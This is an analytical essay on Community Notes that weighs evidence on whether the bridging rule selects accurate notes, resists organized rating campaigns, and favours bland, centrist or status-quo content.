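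When the laypeople could see who had published the article, the average rating from eight of them had a correlation of 0.58 with the average from three fact-checkers. This was not significantly lower than the correlation of 0.62 between one fact-checker and another. With 22 laypeople, it rose to 0.66. The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because averaging the three fact-checkers' ratings cancels some of their individual errors. A fourth fact-checker of the same quality should have a correlation of about 0.72 with that average, so the crowd came close to matching a professional. The laypeople spent well under a minute on each rating and did no research.

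The crowd did best where the fact-checkers agreed. Given one true article and one that was not true, a crowd of 26 laypeople rated the true one higher at least 90% of the time if the fact-checkers had been unanimous, but at most 78% of the time if they had not. The fact-checkers were unanimous on only 49% of the articles. The vaccine reviewers' 96% agreement, though measured on a different scale, suggests that their claims were much easier to judge.

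Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a crowd of only Democrats did not do significantly better than a balanced one. This suggests that most of the crowd's accuracy came from averaging out individual mistakes. The experiment never required the two groups to agree, so it is stronger evidence for balanced panels than for bridging.

Allen and colleagues assigned articles to raters at random and asked about accuracy, whereas Community Notes contributors choose what to rate and judge helpfulness. The researchers warn that their findings may not carry over to Birdwatch, as Community Notes was then called, where organized groups could target particular items. *Trust the crowd* (2026) raises the concern that people who take part in fact-checking on X tend to be heavy users who follow partisan outlets on several sides. They may have more in common with one another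 than members of a representative crowd would.

### Notes on disputed posts in 2026

*Fact-check?*, by Morgan Wack and Patrick Warren, covers politics among other topics and also compares displayed notes with notes that stayed hidden. Wack and Warren collected posts from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of those true. Wack and Warren then looked up which posts had received notes calling them misleading.

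| | Posts Grok judged true | Posts Grok judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wrote a note calling the post misleading | 10.0% | 25.4% |
| X displayed such a note, if someone wrote one | 15.5% | 27.5% |
| X displayed a note, out of all posts | 1.6% | 7.0% |

Grok judged about 71% of the posts that contributors called misleading to be false, and about 81% of those on which X displayed a note. So most of the accuracy came from the note writers, and the raters' approval added about ten percentage points. The likelihood ratio of approval is 27.5 divided by 15.5, or about 1.8, far below the 10 in the invented example of two opposed camps. X displayed notes more often on false posts than on true ones in every topic, including politics.

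Grok's judgments are imperfect, though. Wack and Warren cite an earlier test on 188 posts in which an older version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. In Wack and Warren's own check on a sample of the posts, a second AI system, Perplexity, agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Random errors of this kind make raters look considerably less accurate than they are. If Grok got 15% of the noted posts wrong in each direction, and its mistakes were unrelated to which notes X displays, the real precision would be about 94% instead of 81%, and the likelihood ratio about 4 instead of 1.8.

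A note can be correct even when the post it appears on is true. Wack and Warren found that 37% of the displayed notes on posts that Grok judged true did not dispute the central claim but addressed framing, context, outdated information or side details. Counting these as correct would raise the 81% to about 88%. However, Grok usually replies in public within about a minute, and the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, so contributors may have read its verdict before they wrote or rated notes. In that case, some of the agreement between Grok and the notes is copying, which inflates the 81%.

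### Why approved notes tend to be accurate

One explanation is that raters respond to truth. The headline experiment supports this, since people there had almost no information beyond the claim itself and what they already knew. The 2026 data show a weaker response on X, where raters marked notes "helpful" in 54.7% of ratings when Grok labeled the post false and in 47.8% when it labeled the post true. That difference is small for a single rating but could add up over many.

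Birdwatch raters sometimes rejected good sources. Saeed and colleagues compared raters' opinions of the sources in 656 notes with scores from journalists at an independent rating service. In 238 notes, most raters said the sources were not high-quality, even though the journalists had scored them highly. One of these notes, written about a tweet calling Joe Biden president "in name only", linked to PolitiFact and the Associated Press, and 12 of its 14 raters called the sources unreliable.

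Notes may also be accurate because the sources they cite are accurate. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, analyzed 41,129 notes and found that a link to an outside source multiplied the odds of a "helpful" rating by 2.7. The most discussed question is how much contributors rely on professional fact-checkers, and published estimates vary fourfold.

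Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) give the highest estimate in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* and compare it with a 2024 estimate by Kangur and colleagues. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) give a figure between the two in *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages*.

| Study | What counts as a fact-checking source | Estimate |
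|---|---|---|
| Kangur and colleagues | A shorter list of organizations, with newspapers' fact-checking desks counted as news | 1.2% of links |
| Stewart and colleagues | 185 organizations with accreditation from an international network | 3.2% of notes |
| Borenstein and colleagues | A longer list, plus any web address with a phrase such as "fact-check" in it | At least 5% of notes |

Differing definitions account for much of the spread in these figures. Borenstein and colleagues studied only English notes, but that does not explain the gap between the two larger figures, because Stewart and colleagues found the same 3.2% for English as for all languages together. Borenstein and colleagues also left out notes that defended a post as not misleading and notes about advertising, spam or phishing. Few of those would have cited a fact-checker, so leaving them out probably raised their figure.

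Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful notes rely heavily on professional fact-checking, while Stewart and colleagues, with similar numbers, call the reliance minimal. Both find that notes citing fact-checkers do better with raters. In the first study, such links appear in 7% of notes rated helpful and 1% of those rated not helpful. In the second, 12.7% of notes with an accredited source won approval, compared with 8.1% of the rest. These figures don't prove that the links persuaded raters, because professionals have often already debunked the claims that are easiest to show false, and a note on such a claim might have won approval without citing them.

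Counting links also misses contributors who use a fact-check without linking to it, for example by citing the government report it was based on. Birdwatch contributors had many chances to do this. For roughly nine in ten of the matched tweets, the fact-check was older than the tweet, because users kept repeating claims that professionals had already examined. Saeed and colleagues could only match claims that somebody had checked, so the share of all annotated tweets with an earlier fact-check must be lower. But on 129 tweets, contributors responded before the professionals did. One contributor answered a claim that Biden's approval rating had fallen to 11% by linking to a polling tracker, a week before a professional fact-check appeared.

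Approved notes therefore borrow openly from fact-checkers too rarely for this to explain most of their accuracy. Borrowing from journalism and research in general could explain much more, since 93% of the vaccine notes cited sources of at least moderate credibility. But notes could be accurate without good sources. About 14 of the 205 vaccine notes relied on poor ones, and at least nine of those 14 were entirely accurate, since only five notes in the whole sample were not.

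The two explanations are compatible, because a rater who rewards good sources is responding to evidence of truth. They lead to different predictions if the supply of sources shrinks. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its partnership with US fact-checkers. Stewart and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 30% of fact-checking organizations expected to cut output as a result and 8% thought they might close.

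### Helpful notes that are not fact-checks

A note can also win approval without correcting anything. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the US midterm elections. An AI model classified 1,669 of them as political. Mantzarlis manually checked 5% of the classifications and agreed with 90% of those. Some notes debunked claims by politicians, but many others offered unnecessary context or opinions instead of fact-checks.

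Notes that state opinions make precision hard to define. Suppose that 100 approved notes include 75 true corrections, 5 false ones and 20 opinions. Precision is 94% if an auditor excludes the opinions and 75% if the auditor includes them in the total. The vaccine study's 97.5% may therefore not be comparable with a figure for election notes, even if the corrections in both sets are equally reliable.

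Several published measures of success do not test accuracy. Wojcik and colleagues set out to find notes that are "objectively informative," but their survey tested whether people who saw a note agreed less with the tweet. In the April 2022 round, notes that the bridging method selected made readers about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet. A persuasive false note attached to a true tweet would pass this test too. R Street, a think tank, uses raters' approval as the measure of quality in its 2026 comparison of AI-written and human notes. Meta reports 1.4 million contributors, more than 50,000 notes, and 200 million Americans who saw a note in July 2026. Mündges (2026) objects in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that these figures reveal little about whether the notes work.

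### What a proper test needs

To find out how well approval selects for accuracy, researchers would have to draw random samples of approved, rejected and undecided notes covering the same topics and dates, and have the same people judge their accuracy without knowing each note's status. Solovev and Pröllochs found that raters give notes on political posts fewer "helpful" votes, so approved notes as a whole will contain fewer political claims than unapproved ones. If political claims are also harder to check, approved notes would look more accurate even if raters paid no attention to truth.

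The judges should first decide whether a note makes a checkable claim, then whether the claim is true, ignoring the note's tone and usefulness. Political notes need more than one expert each, because fact-checkers agree less about politics. In the headline experiment, the correlation between fact-checkers was 0.56 on political articles and 0.69 on others. A panel that leaned one way would also raise the suspicion of bias that bridging was meant to overcome.

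It would also help to record whether a professional fact-check existed before each note was written. If approved notes are just as accurate on claims that no professional had examined, borrowing from fact-checkers can't be the main reason for their accuracy. Who wrote each note also matters. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that six AI note writers run by X now dominate the system, and the vaccine study dates from before X admitted them.

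The test doesn't need to be large. If 97.5% of approved notes and 90% of unapproved ones were accurate, checking 205 of each would very probably reveal the difference. X publishes the text and status of every note, more than 3.1 million by October 2026, so anyone with qualified judges could run the test there. Outsiders can't run it on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, because Meta publishes only the notes that raters found helpful.

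## Whether bridging filters propaganda better than majority rule

Every rule for choosing which corrections to display makes mistakes, so supporters of bridging answer its critics by asking which rule makes fewer. The usual alternative is a vote count, which the largest or best-organized faction can win. That faction can then publish propaganda, meaning false or misleading claims that a group spreads to help its own cause. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, the central design principle of X's rule is to prevent capture by a single ideological group.

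*Rescuing Counterspeech* (Peng and Grimmelmann, 2024) considers three other alternatives, each with its own problems. Social networks usually promote the most popular or engaging replies to a post, which may repeat the post's errors. Professional fact-checkers correct errors directly, but many people distrust them. Wojcik and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which about 70% of US Republicans thought fact-checkers favor one side. Under the fairness doctrine, a US rule from 1949 that required broadcasters to air contrasting views on public issues, regulators had no workable standard for deciding which views deserved airtime.

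### A numerical comparison

Suppose 70% of raters belong to one camp and 30% to the other. The table reuses the invented acceptance rates of the friendly and hostile camps, but each figure is now the share of a camp's members who approve a single claim. The last three columns show the results under a simple majority of all raters and under two bridging rules, one requiring 30% approval in each camp and the other 50%.

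| Claim | Larger camp | Smaller camp | All raters | Simple majority | 30% in each camp | 50% in each camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, suits the larger camp | 90% | 40% | 75% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| False, suits the larger camp | 70% | 5% | 50.5% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| True, suits the smaller camp | 40% | 90% | 55% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| False, suits the smaller camp | 5% | 70% | 24.5% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

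When a claim suits the smaller camp, majority rule passes it if it is true and rejects it if it is false. When a claim suits the larger camp, majority rule passes it either way, so only the larger camp can publish its propaganda.

Requiring 30% agreement in each camp passes both true claims and neither false one. This adds a cutoff to Remesh's minimum rule, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes as perhaps the simplest form of bridging. Raising the cutoff to 50% still keeps out the propaganda, but it also keeps out both true claims.

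X's actual threshold is similarly strict. In the simplified setting, where the note intercept is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus 0.5, both true claims score 0.15 and both false ones score about −0.13. X would reject the false claims as unhelpful but leave the true ones undecided, because they fall far short of the 0.40 threshold. Twitter's old 84% rule would also have passed none of the four claims.

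In this example, the vote count would pass both true claims and reject both false ones if a claim needed approval from 53% of all raters. However, that cutoff has to lie between 50.5% and 55%, whereas the per-camp rule works with any cutoff above 5% and up to 40%.

The right cutoff for a vote count also depends on the sizes of the camps. If they are equal, every true claim gets 65% of the vote and every false one gets 37.5%, so a simple majority is enough to separate them. If the larger camp has more than about 74% of the raters, no cutoff can separate them, because the false claim that suits the larger camp gets more votes than the true claim that suits the smaller one. Bridging has its greatest advantage when one camp is much larger than the other.

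A camp can dominate the ratings without having more members. Community Notes contributors mostly choose which notes to rate, so if two camps are the same size but members of one are somewhat more than twice as likely to rate a note, that camp supplies 70% of the ratings. Suppose 100 people have rated the false claim that suits this camp, and the camp then recruits 100 more of its members to approve it. Total approval rises from 50.5% to about 75%, but approval in the other camp stays at 5%.

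### Why a correction needs the support of believers

Peng and Grimmelmann give a different argument for bridging over popularity, based on persuasion. They imagine a false post that one group tends to believe and another tends to doubt. A reply that only the believers like probably repeats the falsehood, while one that only the doubters like may well be correct but won't change the believers' minds. If both groups like a reply, the doubters' approval suggests that it corrects the post, and the believers' approval suggests that it can persuade them.

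This argument assumes we already know the post is false. If the post is true, a false "correction" will please the doubters, and the believers block it by refusing to approve it.

But the argument gives no reason to think a correction is false just because believers reject it. Peng and Grimmelmann would exclude such a correction because it doesn't persuade its main audience. It might still inform readers who belong to neither group, but they have no say in whether it is excluded.

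### Twitter's survey of December 2021

Wojcik and colleagues compared the two rules before Twitter switched from one to the other. Twitter's users were about as lopsided as the invented raters: among survey respondents who identified with one of the two main US parties, about 72% were Democrats after weighting. (The survey excluded Birdwatch contributors, whose balance may have been different.)

The survey covered 7,387 users and 38 notes, each of which had done well under at least one of several candidate rules. Respondents saw a tweet either alone or with its note, then said whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. Notes chosen by the bridging method made people 41% less likely to agree with the claim, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% supermajority rule.

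A third group rated how helpful the notes were. Bridging notes scored higher than notes from the other rules, by about three percentage points among Democrats and about ten among Republicans. The Republican gain is uncertain, given the margins of error. About 47% (±12 points) of Republicans found the bridging notes at least somewhat helpful, compared with 35% (±6 points) for the supermajority notes.

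Respondents also said whether they agreed with the note's own main claim. The table gives the factor by which seeing a note multiplied the odds of agreement, calculated from the regression results.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority notes | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Bridging notes | 2.8 | 1.6 |

The supermajority notes persuaded Democrats and had almost no effect on Republicans, as one would expect if a vote count favors the larger camp. Bridging notes seem to have persuaded both groups, although the Republican figure is probably based on fewer than 200 people.

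The headline gap between 41% and 22% is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two rules selected notes on partly different tweets. In the unweighted data, about 32% of people who saw no note agreed with the tweets in the bridging set, compared with 23% for the supermajority set. Among people who saw a note, agreement was similar for the two sets, at about 21% and 20%. The drop was larger for the bridging set because more people mistakenly agreed with its tweets to begin with.

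The bridging method also selected far fewer notes. Of 4,512 responses about agreement, 1,081 concerned notes selected by bridging and 4,027 concerned notes selected by the supermajority rule. If the responses were spread evenly over the 38 notes, bridging selected about nine and the supermajority rule about 34, with at least five in common. A vote threshold high enough to select only nine notes might have done just as well.

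Twitter's researchers used this survey to choose among the candidate rules, and the winner of such a comparison often owes part of its result to luck. When they tested the chosen method on new notes in April 2022, agreement fell by 26%, close to the supermajority rule's result in December. But the April test did not include the supermajority rule, and some of its notes had scores too low for display, so it can't show which rule is better.

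The survey measured changes in belief, so it could not show which rule selects more accurate notes. The researchers also removed three notes with factual errors before the December survey to avoid misinforming participants, but a test of accuracy would have needed those notes.

Even the effect on belief depends on what people are asked. In April, seeing a note had no significant effect on whether people called the tweet itself accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that many readers accept that a specific claim is wrong but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth. If so, a note can convince readers that a claim in a piece of propaganda is false without changing their belief in its broader message.

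### What changed when Twitter switched rules

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the eight months before the February 2022 switch with the seven months after it. Before the switch, the viewpoint factors of raters and notes formed two distinct clusters. Afterward the clusters gradually became less distinct, and raters divided less neatly into two opposing groups based on how they treated one another. Both changes also appeared among people who rated notes in both periods.

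Among pairs of contributors with a clear pattern of approval or disapproval, the share showing disapproval rose from 32% to 39%. Bertani and colleagues suggest this may be because contributors earn the right to write notes by rating in line with the eventual outcome, and finding a flaw in a note takes less work than checking that its sources support it.

Less partisan ratings would be an advantage for bridging, because the rule would then improve the ratings themselves as well as how they are counted. Under majority rule, contributors can get a note displayed by rallying their own side. Under bridging that achieves little, and a banner in the rating form told contributors so. But the number of raters also more than doubled, from 6,155 to 12,813, and no comparison group kept the old rule, so the new rule may not have caused the change in ratings.

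Bertani and colleagues also applied both rules to the notes from both periods. Bridging reached a verdict of "helpful" or "not helpful" on a smaller share of notes than the 84% rule did. They describe this as trading coverage for broader agreement.

As a test of whether the notes had improved, ten people judged each of 160 notes, 80 drawn at random from each period. About 64% of the judgments on the later notes were "helpful," compared with 58% for the earlier notes. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155); chance alone would produce one at least this large about 15% of the time.

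Even a significant difference would not have shown that bridging selects better notes. The researchers sampled notes regardless of status, so they compared what people wrote in the two periods, and most of those notes were never approved under any rule. The judges also rated helpfulness, as contributors already do, and did not check accuracy. A direct test would apply both rules to the same notes and have experts check those approved under only one.

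### Organized rating campaigns

Requiring approval from both camps makes it harder for a faction to publish a false claim but easier to suppress a true one. Suppose 75 of 100 raters approve a true claim that suits the larger camp, including 12 of the 30 raters in the smaller camp. The claim passes a rule that requires 30% approval in each camp. If 11 more people from the smaller camp reject it, approval there drops to 29% and the claim fails. Under a simple majority, opponents would need 50 more rejections to block it.

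In 2024 Peng and Grimmelmann thought that Community Notes was fairly resistant to manipulation, but they said this might be because its contributors were still relatively early adopters. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work for X, found that agreement across camps is harder to fake than a large number of votes. They also found that organized raters could still fake it for up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes under the core method. X has since added safeguards to that method.

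In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues studied suppression by running X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. The simulation let them count mistakes because they knew how helpful each note truly was, which researchers can't know on the real platform. They made some raters "bad," meaning these raters voted down notes they recognized as helpful but otherwise behaved normally.

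When about 12% of raters consistently did this, even without coordinating, no helpful notes got through. When bad raters attacked only one side's notes, it took about 20% of raters to suppress all of that side's helpful notes, and the other side's notes were almost unaffected. Truong and colleagues also varied how polarized the raters were and whether they preferred to rate notes from their own side or the other. In the combination most vulnerable to manipulation, 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the helpful notes they targeted.

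Consensus-based auditing should catch bad raters, since it drops people who often disagree with the system's provisional verdicts. In simulations where the bad raters were uncoordinated, it removed most of them while they were few. Once they made up more than about 12% of raters, they had enough influence to change the verdicts, so their ratings no longer looked unusual. When the bad raters coordinated, most of those the audit removed were honest.

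At the point of collapse, every note that the simulated system published was unhelpful. The bad raters only voted notes down, and the share of unhelpful notes that got published barely changed, so the collapse came from losing helpful notes rather than from publishing more propaganda. For example, suppose a system publishes 60 of 100 helpful notes and 15 of 300 unhelpful ones, so that 80% of what it publishes is helpful. If bad raters suppress all 60 helpful notes, that figure falls to zero, even though the system still publishes the same 15 unhelpful ones.

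Truong and colleagues did not test majority rule, so their results can't show that bridging is more vulnerable than majority rule. A simple majority rule would probably withstand more saboteurs. If 75% of honest raters approve a note, it keeps its majority until saboteurs make up a third of all raters. The 84% rule would be far more fragile, since a note that 90% of honest raters approve would fail once saboteurs made up about 7%. Much of the vulnerability therefore comes from the high threshold, whether the rule counts all raters together or each camp separately.

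Sabotaging the whole system would take about 128,000 people, or 12% of the 1.07 million raters X had in June 2026. Attacking a single note takes far fewer, and journalists at Columbia University's Tow Center have found people trying it. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes how the Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra, which had more than 160,000 subscribers, posted on X that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code word for methamphetamine. A note refuting the claim was rated helpful about three hours after it was proposed. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note "not helpful," and about a day later the note lost its helpful status.

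The Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other. It is hard to tell how much they achieved. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs found that about 30% of displayed notes lose their helpful status anyway, so the Kennedy note might have disappeared without any campaign. But the journalists could find only campaigns organized in public, so they may have missed others.

### Which propaganda bridging can block

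The Telegram appeals were attempts to remove corrections from the channels' own posts. Bridging only decides which notes appear, so it can keep propaganda out of the notes while leaving propaganda in the posts unanswered. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, found that 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the 2026 US midterms had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). A vote count with a low threshold would probably put notes on more false posts, but it would also publish more false notes.

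When the propaganda is in the notes themselves, bridging works best against notes aimed at one faction. Suppose someone who wants to inflame a dispute writes two false notes, one to please each faction. In the numerical example, a simple majority rule would publish the note that pleases the larger faction, while the 30% rule would block both.

This protection depends on one camp being inclined to reject the claim. A false story about a foreign rival that both camps resent might win 70% approval in each. It would then pass both a simple majority and the rule requiring 50% in each camp, even though that rule blocked both true claims in the example. A propagandist who understands bridging therefore has a reason to pick targets that both camps already dislike.

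## Whether bridging favors bland, centrist or status-quo content

A rule that blocks claims because one camp dislikes them can block claims that people need to hear. Critics say that bridging therefore favors content that is bland, centrist or friendly to the status quo. These are three separate charges, since bland content has little substance, centrist content lies midway between the camps, and status-quo content leaves established positions unchallenged.

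Suppose the council in the example city cut the police budget from $100 million to $80 million. One camp wants to keep the cut and the other wants to reverse it. Each statement in the table is bland, centrist or supportive of the status quo, but only one of the three.

| Statement | Bland | Centrist | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The city needs a different approach to policing." | Yes | No | No |
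| "Restore half of the cut, to $90 million." | No | Yes | No |
| "Keep the budget at $80 million." | No | No | Yes |

### How each bias could arise

Bland claims do well under any rule that counts approval, because a claim that rules out very little gives people few reasons to object. They are also more likely to be true, since "homicides fell" is true whenever "homicides fell by 5%" is true, and in many other cases too. A system can therefore raise its precision, the share of approved claims that are true, by approving vaguer claims, so high precision doesn't show that it avoids favoring bland ones.

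Whether bridging favors the center depends on how people judge proposals and on how the rule combines their votes. Suppose one camp wants a budget of $80 million and the other wants $100 million, and approval in each camp falls from 100% by four percentage points for every $1 million away from the budget it wants. A budget of $80 million then gets 100% in one camp and 20% in the other, while $90 million gets 60% in both. The midpoint scores higher under both Remesh's minimum and Polis's product. In the simplified setting, the two budgets have the same note intercept, 0.10, because average approval across the camps is 60% for each. If approval instead falls slowly at first and then faster, so that $90 million gets 80% in each camp, the midpoint has the higher intercept too.

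This applies only when people judge a statement by its distance from their own position. If they also judge it by the evidence, a statement at one end of the dispute can win. A note with a viewpoint factor of zero doesn't necessarily take a middle position, either. If both camps approve the homicide correction at the same rate, its factor is zero even though it helps one side's argument.

A position isn't more likely to be true because it lies midway between two camps. Suppose one camp believes that homicides fell by 5% and the other that they rose by 15%. The midpoint is a rise of 5%. If homicides actually fell by 5%, the first camp is right and the midpoint is off by ten percentage points. The second camp could also move the midpoint to a rise of 15% by claiming a rise of 35%, with no change in the number of homicides.

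The midpoint's error is the average of the two camps' errors, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. The midpoint is closer to the truth than both camps only if the truth lies between them and the worse camp's error is less than three times the size of the better camp's. If both camps err in the same direction, the less wrong camp is closer to the truth than the midpoint is.

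Bridging can favor the status quo when the camps fail to agree. In a policy consultation, if a proposal doesn't win over both camps, the existing policy stays in place, even if neither camp likes it. By contrast, when no note on Community Notes wins agreement, the post stays uncorrected, whether it defends an established view or attacks one.

### The critics' case

Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, replied to Aviv Ovadya's proposal for bridging on social networks. The reply partly concerns mini-publics, in which a diverse group of citizens spends a few days deliberating on a political question with a moderator and experts. These meetings tend to reduce polarization, but Clyde values them because people leave with opinions they can endorse on reflection, whether or not those opinions bridge divides. An algorithm that promotes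 bridging posts doesn't give most citizens the benefit of that discussion.

Clyde also worries about over-optimization, where a platform pursues one measure so hard that it damages what the measure was supposed to serve. Bridging could soften debate in this way and cause some viewpoints to disappear. Clyde asks whether climate advocates should soften their news about deeply troubling changes, and argues that extremes are sometimes necessary to move society forward.

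The climate example could illustrate any of the three charges. An advocate might soften a forecast by making it vague, by moving it halfway toward what skeptics believe, or by leaving out the call for a new energy policy. If the original forecast was right, the halfway version is wrong, while the other two may be true but less useful. Clyde's essay contains no measurements. It was published in February 2022, the month Twitter switched to bridging.

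Proponents of bridging concede that a particular system might end up promoting mostly harmless, widely acceptable content such as cat videos. They also acknowledge the argument that destructive conflict can drive social change, so reducing it could hold change back. They think bridging may be too neutral a goal on its own where the quality of information matters far more than mutual understanding. They respond that engagement-based ranking also has risks, and that platforms rarely scrutinize it this closely before adopting it.

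### Which topics reach readers

Data from X partly support the critics. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) was written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. It sorted about 27,000 displayed notes from March 2024 to March 2025 by topic. About 52% concerned hard news, such as politics, economics or breaking events, and 48% soft news, such as entertainment and lifestyle. Notes on conspiracy theories mostly addressed fringe beliefs, including a flat earth and a faked moon landing. Notes were less likely to appear on more politically important falsehoods, such as denial of election results.

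An even split may reflect the proportions in which contributors proposed notes, so it doesn't by itself show that bridging favors soft news. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* provides better evidence by giving display rates by topic. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 11.2% of the human-written notes about celebrities and entertainment but only 5.7% of those about politics. If contributors had proposed equal numbers of each, about two-thirds of the displayed notes would have concerned entertainment. So the rating process shifts the mix toward lighter subjects, although some of the undisplayed notes had attracted too few ratings.

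A note on a light subject can still make a definite claim, such as that a popular photograph of a singer is fake. De la Fuente and colleagues also reviewed the 50 notes with the most "helpful" ratings and judged that more than three-quarters addressed the post's claim and gave important context. Those 50 are not typical of all displayed notes, but they show that a note can be both substantial and very popular.

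R Street found that raters most often criticized AI-written notes as unnecessary, which is a more direct sign of blandness. On Meta's platforms, though, Mantzarlis found unnecessary context in election notes that raters had approved.

Controversial falsehoods can also go uncorrected because nobody writes a note. ISD collected 50 widely seen false posts about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, and only 10% carried a displayed note. Half of the rest had at least one proposed note that failed to win enough approval, and the other half had no proposed note. ISD also examined 50 false posts about the identity of the man who tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024. Of those without a displayed note, more than four-fifths had no proposed note. The rating rule did not reject anything when no note was proposed, though contributors may have given up on notes they expected to fail.

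De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that public trust in Community Notes may depend on avoiding controversy. People across the political spectrum appear to trust the system, but that trust might fall if X displayed more notes on divisive subjects. If so, lowering X's threshold to cover more political falsehoods would risk making the notes less persuasive. This remains a hypothesis because ISD did not measure trust before and after any change in coverage.

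One experiment is slight evidence against the idea that bridging favors bland, centrist or status-quo content. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, supporters of Joe Biden and of Donald Trump judged misleading posts that came with either a community note or an expert warning without an explanation. Compared with the warnings, the notes raised the perceived misleadingness of posts that suited the reader's side by 2.4 percentage points among Biden supporters and 4.5 points among Trump supporters. An explanation can therefore help people recognize that a claim they would like to believe is misleading. The experiment does not show whether they would keep trusting a system that corrected their side every day.

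### Uneven outcomes for the two parties

Bridging flags Republicans' posts more often than Democrats', whereas it should flag them about equally often if it forced a compromise between the parties. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 notes that contributors wrote on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed.

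| | Republican posts | Democratic posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.5 |
| Share of those notes that won approval | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.5 |
| Share of all approved notes | 69.79% | 30.21% | 2.3 |

The first two ratios multiply to give the third. Contributors proposed more notes on Republican posts, and the rating process then widened the gap. Republican posts received most of the approved notes in every topic, from 63.7% on the economy to 81.9% on health.

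Renault and colleagues found more posts by Democrats than by Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts from 2014 to 2024, so the 2.3 figure does not simply reflect Republicans posting more. The Republican share had grown, though, since Elon Musk bought the company. The figure also depends somewhat on how the researchers identify party, and falls to 1.7 or 2.1 with two simpler methods.

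Renault and colleagues conclude that Republicans share more misleading content, and that biased raters can't explain the pattern because bridging requires approval from both sides. That conclusion goes further than the data, because the researchers counted a post as misleading if its note was approved, without checking the post itself. If Republican raters were one and a half times as willing as Democratic raters to accept justified corrections of their own side, the same gap in approval rates would appear even with equally misleading posts from both parties. On either explanation, the bridging rule does not produce equal approval rates for notes on the two parties' posts.

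### Established authorities and prominent accounts

The evidence on status-quo bias is mixed. Notes rebutting claims of a flat earth or a faked moon landing defend accepted views, and contributors rely heavily on established institutions. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs) found that 50% of the links in notes went to media outlets and 18% to public authorities. Linking to a public authority raised the odds of a "helpful" rating by about 20%, while linking to scientific literature lowered them by about 12%. Raters may trust officials more than researchers, or they may find a government web page easier to read than a journal article.

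Deference to established sources is harmless when those sources are right, but it becomes a problem when a note challenges an official claim and the best evidence is in a recent paper that few raters can understand.

Prominent people also seem harder to correct. Solovev and Pröllochs found that the odds of a note receiving a "helpful" vote were 23% lower for each standard deviation increase in the number of followers of the account that wrote the post. In Renault and colleagues' data, only 13 of the 1,011 notes proposed on Joe Biden's posts won approval while Biden was president. Fans may be protecting their favorites, but famous accounts may also attract more notes from opponents who just disagree with them.

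At Meta, however, bridging does more in one respect to challenge powerful people than the system it replaced. According to Mantzarlis, the company used to forbid its professional fact-checkers from flagging false posts by politicians, whereas its Community Notes program corrects a fairly small number of them.

### Making the same fact easier to accept

Whether a correction is palatable depends on its wording and sources as well as its substance, so a contributor may be able to win over the other camp without weakening an unwelcome correction. In R Street's data, X displayed 15.8% of AI-written political notes, nearly three times the rate for human-written ones. Raters praised the AI notes for their directness, sourcing and neutral tone. All of them cited at least one source, compared with 87.8% of human notes, and their median length was 363 characters against 245, so brevity or evasiveness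 does not explain their success. But AI writers also choose which posts to work on, and they may choose falsehoods that are easier to correct.

The political leaning of a note's source has a small effect on whether raters find the note helpful. Solovev and Pröllochs estimate that linking to a highly partisan website such as Breitbart makes a "helpful" rating about 7% less likely than linking to a source such as Reuters. Partisan sources on either side lowered approval, and left-leaning ones lowered it more. Tone had an even smaller effect, with an increase of one standard deviation in positive sentiment raising the odds of a "helpful" vote by about 2%. Both effects are tiny compared with the effect of citing any source at all. However, they compared different notes, and notes with better sources may also make better-supported claims.

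Researchers can change a headline's wording without changing its topic. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, asked 179 Republicans to rate opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. An AI model had replaced emotive words in some of the headlines with milder ones, which did not affect how trustworthy readers found them. In a second experiment, the model reframed the issue itself. Conservatives rated the reframed headlines as more trustworthy and more complete, and were more willing to engage with them. Liberals did not react against the new versions.

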